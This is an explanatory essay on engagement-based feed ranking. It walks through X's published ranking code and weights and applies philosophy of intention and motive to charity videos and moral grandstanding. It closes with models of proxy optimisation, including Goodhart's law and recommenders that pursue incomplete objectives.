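# Algorithms that reward engagement or virality without regard to ethical intention

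## How does a feed decide what to show?

Social media platforms such as X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube hold far more posts than anyone could look at, so software selects a small number for each visit and puts them in order. This ordered list is the user's feed. Most large platforms order it mainly by engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. The software estimates how a given viewer would respond to each available post, combines the estimates into a ranking score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. This method is called engagement-based ranking. The score reflects what viewers are likely to do and doesn't measure why an author posted something or whether the act in a video was good. For example, one person may give money to a stranger out of pity while a friend films, and another may do it to gain followers.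 Their videos may look much the same, and if viewers respond to them in the same way, both videos receive the same score.

Platforms cannot directly measure how worthwhile a person found a post, so they use engagement as a proxy. They count taps and seconds spent viewing, and treat these as evidence. Virality is the rapid spread of a post across thousands or millions of viewers, as users share it and ranking software keeps recommending it to more people. A ranking score, by contrast, applies to one post and one viewer at one moment.

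### How engagement becomes money

Most of these platforms are free to join and make their money mainly from advertising. Advertisements appear between posts, so a user who stays longer sees more of them, and a record of what the user tapped and watched helps the platform choose which ones to show. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported $46.6 billion in advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2025, a 22 per cent rise that PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) attributes partly to AI-driven advertising systems.

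The link between ranking and revenue is usually indirect. X's published formula for ordinary posts has no term for income, and a separate part of the software adds advertisements to the feed. But more time on a platform can mean more room for advertisements, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* observed. In October 2026, Elon Musk, the owner of X, announced that the platform would get better at predicting how long people look at posts. He attached a chart of daily "user active seconds" and claimed exponential growth. Nobody outside the company has verified the chart, and the announcement did not establish that revenue was Musk's reason for the change. Some platforms also share income with the people who post, through programmes whose payments rise with the audience or the interaction a post attracts.

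The behaviour that platforms count has changed. Early recommendation systems relied on clicks, which favour a tempting title even if the viewer leaves at once. YouTube turned towards watch time in 2012, and Facebook gave more weight to comments and other exchanges between users in 2018. By 2023 Twitter, now X, used a formula that added up several predicted interactions, each with its own weight. Platforms adjust such weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since publishing it. X's October 2026 change partly returns to measuring time. One new model predicts viewing time and another searches for posts that people read to the end, though an outrageous claim can hold readers as well as a careful explanation can. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed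 X's algorithm*, the company has not disclosed how much either model counts beside likes and replies.

### From a few thousand posts to a few dozen

The process is easiest to study on X because the company has published much of the code for its default feed, "For You", while YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep most of theirs private. X released a first version of the code in January 2026 and larger ones in May and August.

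When a user opens the app, the software first gathers candidates, the posts that could appear. X (2026) describes two main sources in its code documentation. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix finds posts by strangers. One neural network converts the user's characteristics and past engagement into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a second network does the same for posts. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals, which are the closest matches to the user. The full pool of candidates comes to a few thousand posts per request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the August release of the code with the help of AI.

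Thunder stores reposts along with original posts, so when someone reposts a post, it can enter their followers' candidate pools. The system then scores the post separately for each follower, and some of them may repost it in turn. A post can go viral this way even though the formula has no term for virality.

Next the software fetches details about each candidate post, such as its text, its author and the length of any video. It then removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts with words the user has muted, and subscriber-only posts the user has not paid for.

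The remaining candidates go to the ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The model uses the viewer's engagement history to estimate the probability that the viewer will take each of a list of actions on each candidate. The documentation lists fifteen actions. Eleven are more or less welcome to an author: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, expanding a photo, watching a video, lingering, and following the author. The other four express displeasure: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. By August the list had grown to about sixty predictions, including whether the viewer would copy a post's link and how many seconds they would spend on the post.

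The model scores each candidate post independently, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the same batch. This lets X save computation by reusing scores. It keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and a user who refreshes within that time may get a feed drawn from the same pool.

A separate piece of code then combines the predictions. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

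Score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Welcome actions have positive weights and the four hostile ones have negative weights. The software sorts the candidate posts by score and selects the top 50, of which about 35 reach the screen. It selects extra posts because the final checks remove deleted posts, spam and gore, and keep only the best-scoring branch of any conversation.

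X says in the same documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The model now learns what is relevant to a user from engagement records, without hand-written rules about content. But people at X choose the weights that determine how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted like.

### What the weights are

The January release omitted the weights. The August release included them and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch article reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The August column below combines figures from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* with the negative weights listed by Social Media Today; both sources give −234 for reporting a post. The December column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. Its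 figures have no other confirmation, and it gives none for an ordinary reply.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post, where author and viewer follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Block | −31 | −31.2 |
| Not interested | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

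*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post. It does not count the likes and reports a post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread after the August release, was therefore mistaken, even though 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are far rarer than likes, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny, and without a large weight it would never affect the order of a feed. The weights thus partly make up for how rarely people take an action, as the code's own comments indicate. Effort may also matter, since a like takes one tap and a reply takes some thought, but the blog offers this only as a plausible explanation.

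So hostile users cannot lower a post's score by a fixed amount per report through this formula. Coordinated reports might still affect the model's training data or trigger moderation elsewhere in the system.

The settings also change over time, so each figure in the table gives a setting as of a particular date. By Mick's reading, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose in four steps between August and December, from −43.2 to −55.72, while the penalty for a report did not change.

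Outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly what X has published. In January the company described the code as representative of its internal model apart from "specific scaling optimizations". Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that spammers would study them. X did let external specialists review the August code before its release. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether partial publication brings any clarity, because Grok's role in choosing posts remains uncertain. X itself describes the score as a weighted sum of predicted actions, but the reported values of the individual weights come from outsiders who read the files.

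### Two posts compared

A small example with invented probabilities shows what the August weights do. Suppose the software is scoring two posts for the same viewer. Post A is a photograph of a community garden, and post B is a jibe at the people who run it. The model gives A a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply. For B it gives 0.04 and 0.05. Leaving out every other action:

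Post A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

Post B: (0.5 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.05) = 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27

The jibe scores much higher, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from the expected reply.

B's score falls if there is a chance that the viewer will report it. At a probability of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, the report term subtracts 0.117 and leaves B with 0.153, still ahead of A, the garden post. At 0.001, it subtracts 0.234 and leaves B with 0.036, well behind A. The two posts tie at about one chance in 1,400. Tapping "not interested" is a milder signal with a weight of −43, so it needs a higher probability to have the same effect, and a one-in-250 chance is just enough to put B behind A.

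The negative weights are large enough that a post many people would report can fall a long way. But disapproval lowers a score only when the model predicts that viewers will express it through one of the negative actions. An angry reply from a viewer who finds the jibe contemptible adds as much as an admirer's reply, because the reply term does not depend on what the reply says. A viewer who dislikes the jibe just as much but scrolls on in silence subtracts nothing, though a short look adds less than a long one.

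How much less depends on viewing time, which has a weight of 0.004 per second. If the viewer would watch the garden for 50 seconds and the jibe for 5, the scores, without any risk of a report, become 0.30 for the garden and 0.29 for the jibe. According to the blog, such sums should not be read as exchange rates between behaviours, because the way the model scales its predictions affects how much each term contributes.

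X also adjusts the score according to whether the author and viewer follow each other. If they do, and the post is an original, it adds 15 to the reply weight. If each author in the example and the viewer followed each other, the garden photograph would score 0.25 and the jibe 1.02. Both scores rise, but the gap between them widens because the bonus applies only to the predicted reply. If the viewer does not follow the account that posted, X multiplies the whole score by 0.75. That would lower the jibe's score from 0.27 to about 0.20, still twice the score of a garden photograph from an account the viewer follows.

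### What else goes into the order

X applies several corrections after the sum, including the discount for strangers, which complicates the claim that the feed simply maximises engagement. It moves posts whose negative terms outweigh the positive ones into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts. When one author has several posts, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Another procedure balances score against variety to keep near-identical posts from crowding the top of the feed. In August, a provision for newcomers could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. According to Mick, the December version covers accounts with up to 50,000 followers and tries their posts only on people who read the language.

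Safety rules operate separately from the score. They can allow a post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. They are stricter for recommendations than for posts from accounts the viewer follows, and the August code applies 26 extra checks to recommendations. A spam detector that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts. X accepts such mistakes in recommendations but avoids them for accounts the viewer follows, so a post may reach only its author's followers. The advertising software can also change the final order, moving ordinary posts to keep advertisements away from material that might embarrass a brand.

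No large platform ranks by engagement alone, and the other factors are easiest to inspect on X. Some platforms ask users directly. YouTube surveys viewers about their satisfaction with videos, and X inserts a survey at the twelfth place in some feeds, though the fifteen actions in its documentation do not include answering a survey. Instagram gives users a control instead. In *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?*, Vicente writes that the head of Instagram presented a feature in October 2025 that lets people "tune" their feeds by topic. She suspected that a well-tuned feed might keep people scrolling for longer, which would make the control another source of engagement.

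X has also started to treat some engagement as suspect. Its code contains a 70 per cent cut, not switched on as of December, for strangers' posts that draw more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or an unusual number of link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity", but the test uses ratios of behaviour and does not examine the post's content. A spam check that runs on Grok comes closer to the author's purpose by labelling posts that appear to push people into replying, sharing or clicking. Since the December release, the software has looked up those labels for the 200 leading candidates in each feed. Mick quotes X's description of the label for replies: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The final switch is not in the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force, though he thinks it likely. Under such a rule, the jibe at the gardeners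 would lose 0.25 of its 0.27 and fall far behind the photograph, if the spam check recognised it as bait.

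## What is ethical intention, and whose intention is at stake?

X's label for posts that push people into replying is a guess about what the author wants. But people who complain that feeds ignore ethical intention don't always mean the author's intention. In one popular kind of charity video, a creator pretends to be short of money, asks a poor stranger for help, and rewards the stranger's generosity with a wad of cash. One complaint is about the author, because the ranking score doesn't record whether the creator wanted to help or wanted followers. Another is about the viewer, who may watch to the end and still wish that such videos did not exist. A third is about what the designers of the ranking wanted it to achieve. The last is about the act itself, and whether it is good to trick a poor person and then pay them.

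A single post can be good in one of these respects and bad in another. A vain creator can do a good deed, and engineers who hoped to bring friends together can build software that promotes quarrels. Even the last complaint, which seems unrelated to anyone's state of mind, may involve intention, because what a person is doing often depends on what they mean to bring about.

### Intention and motive

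An intention is what a person means to bring about by an act. A motive is the desire or feeling that moves the person to act, such as duty, pity or the hope of fame. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that whether an act is right depends only on the intention. A man who saves someone from drowning does right, in his view, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid for his trouble. His motive affects what we should think of him, but not whether the rescue was right.

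The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him, and Davies argued that this motive keeps the rescue from being morally right. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant intends to torture the man, and pulling him from the water is only the first step of that act, so he is doing something different from the ordinary rescuer. Under Mill's rule, a motive can affect the morality of an act only if it changes what the person does.

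Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), gave motive a larger role. He describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. The merchant treats his customers honestly, but he does so because a fixed price is good for business. His conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because Kant thinks only acts done from duty have moral worth. The philosopher Velleman makes the contrast plainer with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract customers, while the other would rather cheat them and refrains only because cheating is forbidden. Kant credits only the second shopkeeper with moral worth.

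Kant's standard is stricter than most people's. He denies moral worth even to a kind man who helps others because their happiness pleases him. He treats that man's sympathy like the love of honour, which he says deserves praise and encouragement when it happens to serve the common good, but not esteem. Someone who gives money out of pity while a friend films would fail Kant's test, as would someone who gives it to gain followers, though both could still be doing what duty requires.

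Kant and Mill therefore agree that a self-interested person can do the right thing, but Kant counts the bad motive against the moral worth of the act, whereas Mill counts it against the person. On either view, a ranking algorithm could promote right acts without information about motives, unless the motive changed the act. It would need that information to identify the people who deserve admiration.

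### One act under several descriptions

In his reply to Davies, Mill assumes that we can tell what act a person is performing, which is harder than it sounds. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* that one act has many true descriptions. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page that reprints passages from the book, explains her test, which is to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" If they answer with a reason, the act is intentional under that description, but if they answer "I didn't know I was", it isn't.

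Suppose an engineer raises the weight that a feed's ranking gives to predicted replies. This one act can be described as changing a number in a file, as giving more prominence to posts that start conversations, or, if insults draw the most replies, as moving insults up the feed. Asked why, the engineer might say "to get people talking", which makes the act intentional under the second description. The engineer could fairly say "I didn't know it did that" about the insults until somebody measured the effect and told them. A weighted sum has no reasons, so the question "why?" has to go to the people who chose the weights.

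Philosophers disagree about whether an engineer who knows about the insults intends them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that people intend every consequence they foresee from a voluntary act. Anscombe thought people intend only what they choose as an end or as a means to it, and merely foresee the rest. On her view, an engineer who wants conversation and regrets the insults foresees them without intending them, while one who wants the insults because they keep people replying does intend them. Anscombe did not think the distinction excused everything, and wrote that unscrupulousness about likely deaths in war could turn killing into murder.

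In another of Anscombe's examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine but the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Engagement data resemble the detective's record, with the viewer in the shopper's place. When someone opens an app to answer one message and spends forty minutes watching strangers argue, the log is accurate, but by their own standards they have spent the time badly. Software that learns only from the log cannot detect that mistake. Asking people what they meant to do is only a partial remedy, because they may overstate how good their intentions were.

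### Charity videos

Charity videos can greatly benefit the people in them. Vehkasalo's *The Kindness Influencers* describes a video in which two creators, Joshua Liljenquist and Samuel Weidenhofer, meet Sheena, a homeless woman, and her one-year-old child on a Minnesota street in winter. They gave her a bundle of cash and started a crowdfunding campaign that raised over half a million dollars within weeks and paid for a house. Another of Weidenhofer's videos raised $1.6 million for Ed Bambas, an 88-year-old man who was still working, whom Weidenhofer had approached at his workplace as if in passing. The creators gain too, and by the December before the article appeared, Liljenquist had 6 million followers on Instagram and 10 million on TikTok.

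The American YouTuber Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, drew the fiercest argument with a video in which he paid for a thousand people to have cataract operations. MediaCat's *Altruism and the algorithm* quotes a critic who wrote that he "cares about poor and disabled people because they make him money". In Mill's terms, this criticizes Donaldson but doesn't make the operations any less right, since they helped the patients see whatever his motive was. Donaldson also closely resembles Kant's merchant, because his generosity attracts his audience. But outsiders can't tell how much he also wanted to help, and he could have had both motives.

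The trick and the camera are harder to set aside, because they are part of the act. A man who gives a stranger cash has a different intention from one who does so in order to publish the stranger's tears. In *Can filming good deeds do more harm than good?*, Minks (2023) objects that creators often film vulnerable people without their consent. MediaCat also questions whether people can freely consent when someone is offering them a life-changing sum. Both articles are commentary, and neither measures how often creators fail to ask for consent. Still, the concern about consent doesn't depend on the creator's motive, since someone who films purely out of kindness also needs permission.

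Even a small gift from a well-meaning giver can go wrong. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes a 19-second clip by Harrison Pawluk, a young TikTok creator in Melbourne. He asks an older woman in a food hall to hold a bouquet while he puts on his jacket, then wishes her a lovely day and walks off without it. After the clip had drawn nearly 65 million views, the woman, Maree, said she felt patronised and exploited. "I feel like clickbait," she said. Pawluk made a qualified apology but said he would carry on. He said he knew his "true intentions" and that if even 1 per cent of viewers went out and did something good, he would have done good himself.

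Anscombe separated what a person does on purpose from the further intention with which they do it. In her comparison, a good cause doesn't make forging a cheque acceptable. Pawluk purposely filmed a woman who had no idea she was in a video, with the further intention of inspiring viewers. That hope doesn't settle whether he should have filmed her. Anscombe also rejected the idea that people can choose their intentions by telling themselves a suitable story while they act. If Maree's unguarded reaction was the means of making the video work, Pawluk intended to use it, whatever else he had in mind.

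Some creators go further than Pawluk. In TikTok's "honesty test" videos, the creator plants money and waits to see whether a stranger returns it. Those who keep it face public shaming. The hashtag had 70 million views when MediaCat wrote about it. The comparison with Mill's tyrant is useful here, although the stakes are far lower. If the creator means to expose whoever fails, leaving the money is the first step of a public trial, even when the stranger passes and goes home with a reward. Other creators invent the need itself, as in staged animal rescues, where there may be no benefit to weigh against the deceit.

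A formula like X's predicts how viewers will react to a video. The person in the video is usually not one of those viewers, so Maree's distress would affect the score only if it changed what the viewers did.

### Sharing a hateful post to condemn it

A well-meant action can also have a bad result. Suppose a user reposts a post that abuses refugees, adding a comment that calls it disgraceful. Her repost shows the abuse to her followers and adds to the post's engagement. X's formula counts a predicted quote or repost in the post's favour whatever the user means by it, as it does with an angry reply.

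By Anscombe's test, the condemnation is intentional. So is showing the post to her followers, because they have to see it to understand what she is condemning. It is less clear whether she intends the post to spread to strangers. She may not know that her repost could help the software recommend it more widely, or she may know and think condemning the post is worth it. A screenshot would let her attack the words without reposting the original. If she knows that and reposts it anyway, she can't say she didn't realise she was helping it spread, though she might still say she never wanted it to.

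The author of the abuse has a bad purpose and the person who shares it has a good one, but the effect on the refugees may be the same as if someone who approved of it had shared it. A ranking that rewarded good motives could make matters worse by giving the repost extra exposure. To avoid this, it would have to be based on the repost's effects as well as the sharer's motives.

### Moral grandstanding

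The same user may also want her followers to see how much she cares. In *Moral Grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke (2016) define grandstanding as saying something about a moral issue in order to convince others that one is morally respectable. The desire for recognition need not be the speaker's only or strongest motive, but it must be strong enough that she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her.

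Tosi and Warmke list several common forms of grandstanding. People pile on, repeating what others have already said to be seen on the right side. They also ramp up, as when one person says that a senator deserves censure, the next says that anyone who really cared about justice would remove the senator from office, and another proposes criminal charges. Some find moral problems where none exist, display more outrage than the case deserves, or announce that their view needs no defence. Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding makes the public cynical about moral talk, wears out people's capacity for outrage and pushes groups towards extremes. They also call it a kind of free riding, because grandstanders benefit from honest moral discussion without keeping to its rules.

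They inferred these effects mainly from general findings in social psychology and did not measure them on a feed. They concede that grandstanding sometimes does good, for example by pressuring people to reform something that would otherwise have escaped attention. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reviewer of their later book, *Grandstanding*, was not convinced that grandstanding is a significant cause of the hostility they describe.

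Evan Westra, in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, gives that concession more weight. He argues that many harmful customs survive because people believe their peers follow them and expect others to do the same. His example is duelling in Britain. Gentlemen had long known the moral arguments against it, and some privately accepted them on the eve of a duel. The practice ended when a popular press mocked it and duelling came to seem dishonourable. On this view, people who pile on, which Tosi and Warmke count as a fault, can give onlookers useful evidence of what their peers will and won't accept, even if many in the crowd are hoping to impress.

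In *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, Fanciullo and Hill reply to Westra that people who state a norm sincerely provide the same information, so the desire to look good adds nothing. Once that desire becomes common, it also makes everyone's statements less reliable as evidence. In their example, the same Facebook profile picture supporting Black Lives Matter could come from a user who believes in the cause, one who believes in it and also wants approval, one who has no strong views and is following a fad, or one who is hiding the opposite opinion.

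Fanciullo and Hill are more convincing about what the motive contributes, but Westra's point about custom still holds, since insincere condemnation can change what people expect of one another. Feeds create a difficulty for both sides. Onlookers who judge their peers' views by the posts they see need a fair sample of posts, and engagement-based ranking does not provide one. Twenty furious posts at the top of a feed may come from twenty people out of several thousand.

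### Results or hearts

A platform could argue that its users' intentions are none of its business. Sheena has a house and the cataract patients can see, so hiding such videos because the creators enjoyed the applause would be perverse. The user who shared abuse to condemn it meant well and may have done harm. Outsiders also usually can't tell what motivated someone. Tosi (2017), in *Moral grandstanding*, warns readers that they probably don't know enough to accuse anyone of grandstanding, and Westra adds that the accusation can be a way of silencing people with legitimate complaints. A company that demoted posts for impure motives would be making that accusation millions of times a day. On this view, a platform should consider whether a post helps or harms people and ignore the author's motives.

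Much of this is right, and it rules out ranking posts by the purity of their authors. It does not support ranking by engagement, because likes and viewing time are not the results that matter to Sheena or Maree. It also treats motive and intention as the same thing. Mill thought that motive had nothing to do with the morality of an act, but he would still have wanted to know whether the man pulling someone from the water meant to save him or torture him.

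Motives also matter for a practical reason, found in both Kant and Mill, which is that they are evidence of what someone will do next. Kant says that when people do right for some reason other than morality, their good conduct is "only contingent and precarious". The merchant charges fair prices only as long as they are profitable. Mill says that a motive matters greatly to our judgement of a person when it reveals a settled disposition that is likely to lead to useful or hurtful actions.

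Suppose two creators each give a homeless man $400 on camera, and their videos do equally well. Both then discover that viewers stay longer if the man first has to beg, or if the creator pretends to take the money back. The creator who wanted to help has a reason to refuse, while the one who wanted views has a reason to try it and may then find it easier to go further. Viewers couldn't have seen this difference in the earlier videos, because until then treating the man kindly had also been rewarded. Minks raises a similar question when she asks how many of these creators would keep giving without a camera. She thinks few would, but calls this a gut feeling.

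This argument has limits. Kant offered no evidence for his claim that people without a moral motive will do wrong more often than right. Self-interest can keep someone honest for years if customers can easily go elsewhere, as his own example of the merchant suggests. A single video is also weak evidence of a person's settled disposition. Better evidence comes from choices where doing good means losing views, such as whether creators delete a popular clip when its subject objects or help people who refuse to be filmed.

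A feed also affects how often creators face that choice. Kant's merchant did not set the conditions of his market, but the people who choose a platform's ranking weights decide much of what gets rewarded there. If they reward the begging, a creator who wants views can go from generous acts to cruel ones without any change of motive.

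## Why can a metric rise while its purpose is missed?

A ranking score like X's adds up predictions about viewers' behaviour, so if viewers respond in the same way to a man who gives money out of pity and one who does it to gain followers, changing the weights cannot separate the two. The model that makes the predictions may still pick up signs of intention, but these affect the score only as far as they help to predict what viewers will do. Meta says that Facebook's feed draws on thousands of signals, and some of them could hint at an author's purpose, such as an account posting a new kitten rescue every day. A model that can detect staged rescues will rank them lower if viewers tend to scroll past them, but higher if viewers stay to argue about whether they were real.

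Whether ranking a feed by engagement mostly promotes good posts depends on how closely engagement tracks a post's worth and on how selective the feed is. A platform could argue that such a feed should mostly promote good posts, even though the ranking formula has no term for goodness, because people mostly engage with things they value.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual explanation is that people game the measure, as when teachers drill pupils for a test, but part of the effect appears even if nobody changes their behaviour.

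Suppose every candidate post has a score and a worth, where worth is whatever a feed ought to promote, such as honest kindness or posts that viewers are glad to have seen. Suppose too that score and worth jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A feed that fills 35 places from 3,500 candidates by score takes the top 1 per cent, whose scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their average worth, in standard deviations above the mean worth, is 2.67 times the correlation between score and worth.

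| Correlation between score and worth | Average worth of the top 1% by score | Average worth of the top 0.1% by score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 3.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.51 |

If score and worth have a correlation of 0.5, ranking by score selects posts that are well above average in worth, though only half as far above average as the posts a perfect measure would select. About one in fifteen is worse than the average candidate. With no correlation, ranking by score is no better than choosing at random. With a correlation of −0.15, which would barely show on a graph, the chosen posts are worse on average than a random selection. Being more selective also widens the gap between score and worth. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations for the top 1 per cent and 1.7 for the top 0.1 per cent.

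These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real feed. Engagement does not follow a bell curve, since a few posts attract most of it. The correlation may also differ at the top of the range. For example, a slightly provocative post may start a good discussion, while the most provocative ones may only provoke. Creators can also alter the correlation by changing what they make once they learn what raises the score.

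### Chips and salad

People can spend time on things they don't value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform, like the host, wants only to make users happy but can see only how much they consume.

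In their model, a user goes through a series of posts or videos. After each one, the user's impulsive side, which they call system 1, reacts first. With probability p it carries the user straight on to the next item. Otherwise the considered side, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness". The expected length of a session, in items, and the expected net benefit to the user are:

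Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the items that follow because the user stays on impulse. Users who expect a negative benefit stay away, so session length drops to zero.

In an invented example, each item is worth 2, the user's other activities are worth 1, and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. If the content has no moreishness, the user sees five items and gains 5. With p at 0.5, the session grows to six items and the gain falls to 4. With p at 0.8, the user sees nine items and gains 1. With p at five-sixths, the session reaches ten items and the user gains nothing, and beyond that point the user quits. If the platform instead keeps p at zero and holds the user's interest for longer, raising q to 0.9, the session again reaches ten items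 but the user gains 10, a difference the platform would miss if it looked only at session length.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the first pattern is general. If only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero benefit. Engagement would climb steadily until people abruptly quit, like users who delete an account they had been opening all day.

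Moreish content can benefit the user in this model. Impulse and enjoyment often go together, so suppose the value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the user does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of just over six items and a gain of about 6.5. Up to that point, the extra engagement is good for the user. The longest sessions, at fourteen or fifteen items, come when p is about 0.9 and again leave the user with no gain.

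The platform in this model does not seek profit, so the result does not depend on greed. But the model assumes that the considered self's wishes are the user's real ones, which is open to dispute. Someone may plan to read long articles, watch football clips instead and have a better evening. The model also assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them, so they never keep visiting at an expected loss. People who underestimate the pull of a feed could end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

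### How much patience it takes to steer a feed

Users can try to correct the software by ignoring what they don't want to see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the chips model to find out how much foresight this takes. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. Since she listens to the singer for longer, software that maximises listening time will offer her the singer's songs. To change this, she has to decline them and forgo the pleasure until the software can identify what kind of listener she is.

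This is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. If calm music gives her a reward of b and the singer gives her a smaller reward of a, she must plan over more than b/(b − a) steps. That means more than five steps for rewards of 10 and 8, and more than ten for rewards of 10 and 9, because the sacrifice takes longer to make up for when the two rewards are closer. A less patient listener keeps playing the singer, and the software never changes. This threshold applies when other users' tastes pull the software strongly towards the singer. If enough listeners share her taste, they can steer the software without planning that far ahead.

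A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier, because it lets her show her preference without refusing every song. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the rewards are 10 and 8, and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. X's "not interested" option looks like such a button. But Shirali assumes that the software knows users' strategies and that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and real users have to guess at both.

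### What the formula leaves out

These models concern viewers who would regret their own behaviour. A formula can also fail people who never use the app, such as Maree, the woman with the bouquet, because it omits something that matters to them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine pursues only some of the things its designer values.

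In one model, the designer values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so gaining more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. The machine's objective includes some of these attributes but omits at least one, and the machine improves that objective as far as it can. If it settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

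That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a worse result. If no attribute can grow or shrink for ever while overall value stays at or above some fixed level, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes overall value below any given level, however low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The objective includes only the first two, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the software raises the first pair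 together and lowers the second pair to make room, the total climbs to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The sum of the two measured attributes rises throughout, from 2 to about 14. These starting values are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall when they ran their own version.

The assumptions also imply that some omissions do little harm. A feed whose formula leaves out kindness will promote cruelty only if cruelty brings in more of something the formula counts. Donaldson's cataract operations drew an audience by helping the patients, so kindness and engagement went together. The two conflict when a homeless man's begging holds viewers for longer than the gift does. Real feeds are also far from perfectly optimised, and their owners can intervene. In the same model, the designer can end up better off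 by revising the objective at regular intervals, as platforms do when they change their weights, but only if the designer notices what is being lost.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, uses the term "functional misalignment" for a systematic mismatch between what software optimises, predicting observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions should serve. The mismatch occurs even though the software works as designed. Lerman describes three mechanisms. First, quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so they dominate the data. Second, the software's choices influence what people do next, which becomes new training data. Third, across millions of users, these loops can produce effects that nobody planned, such as hostility between groups.

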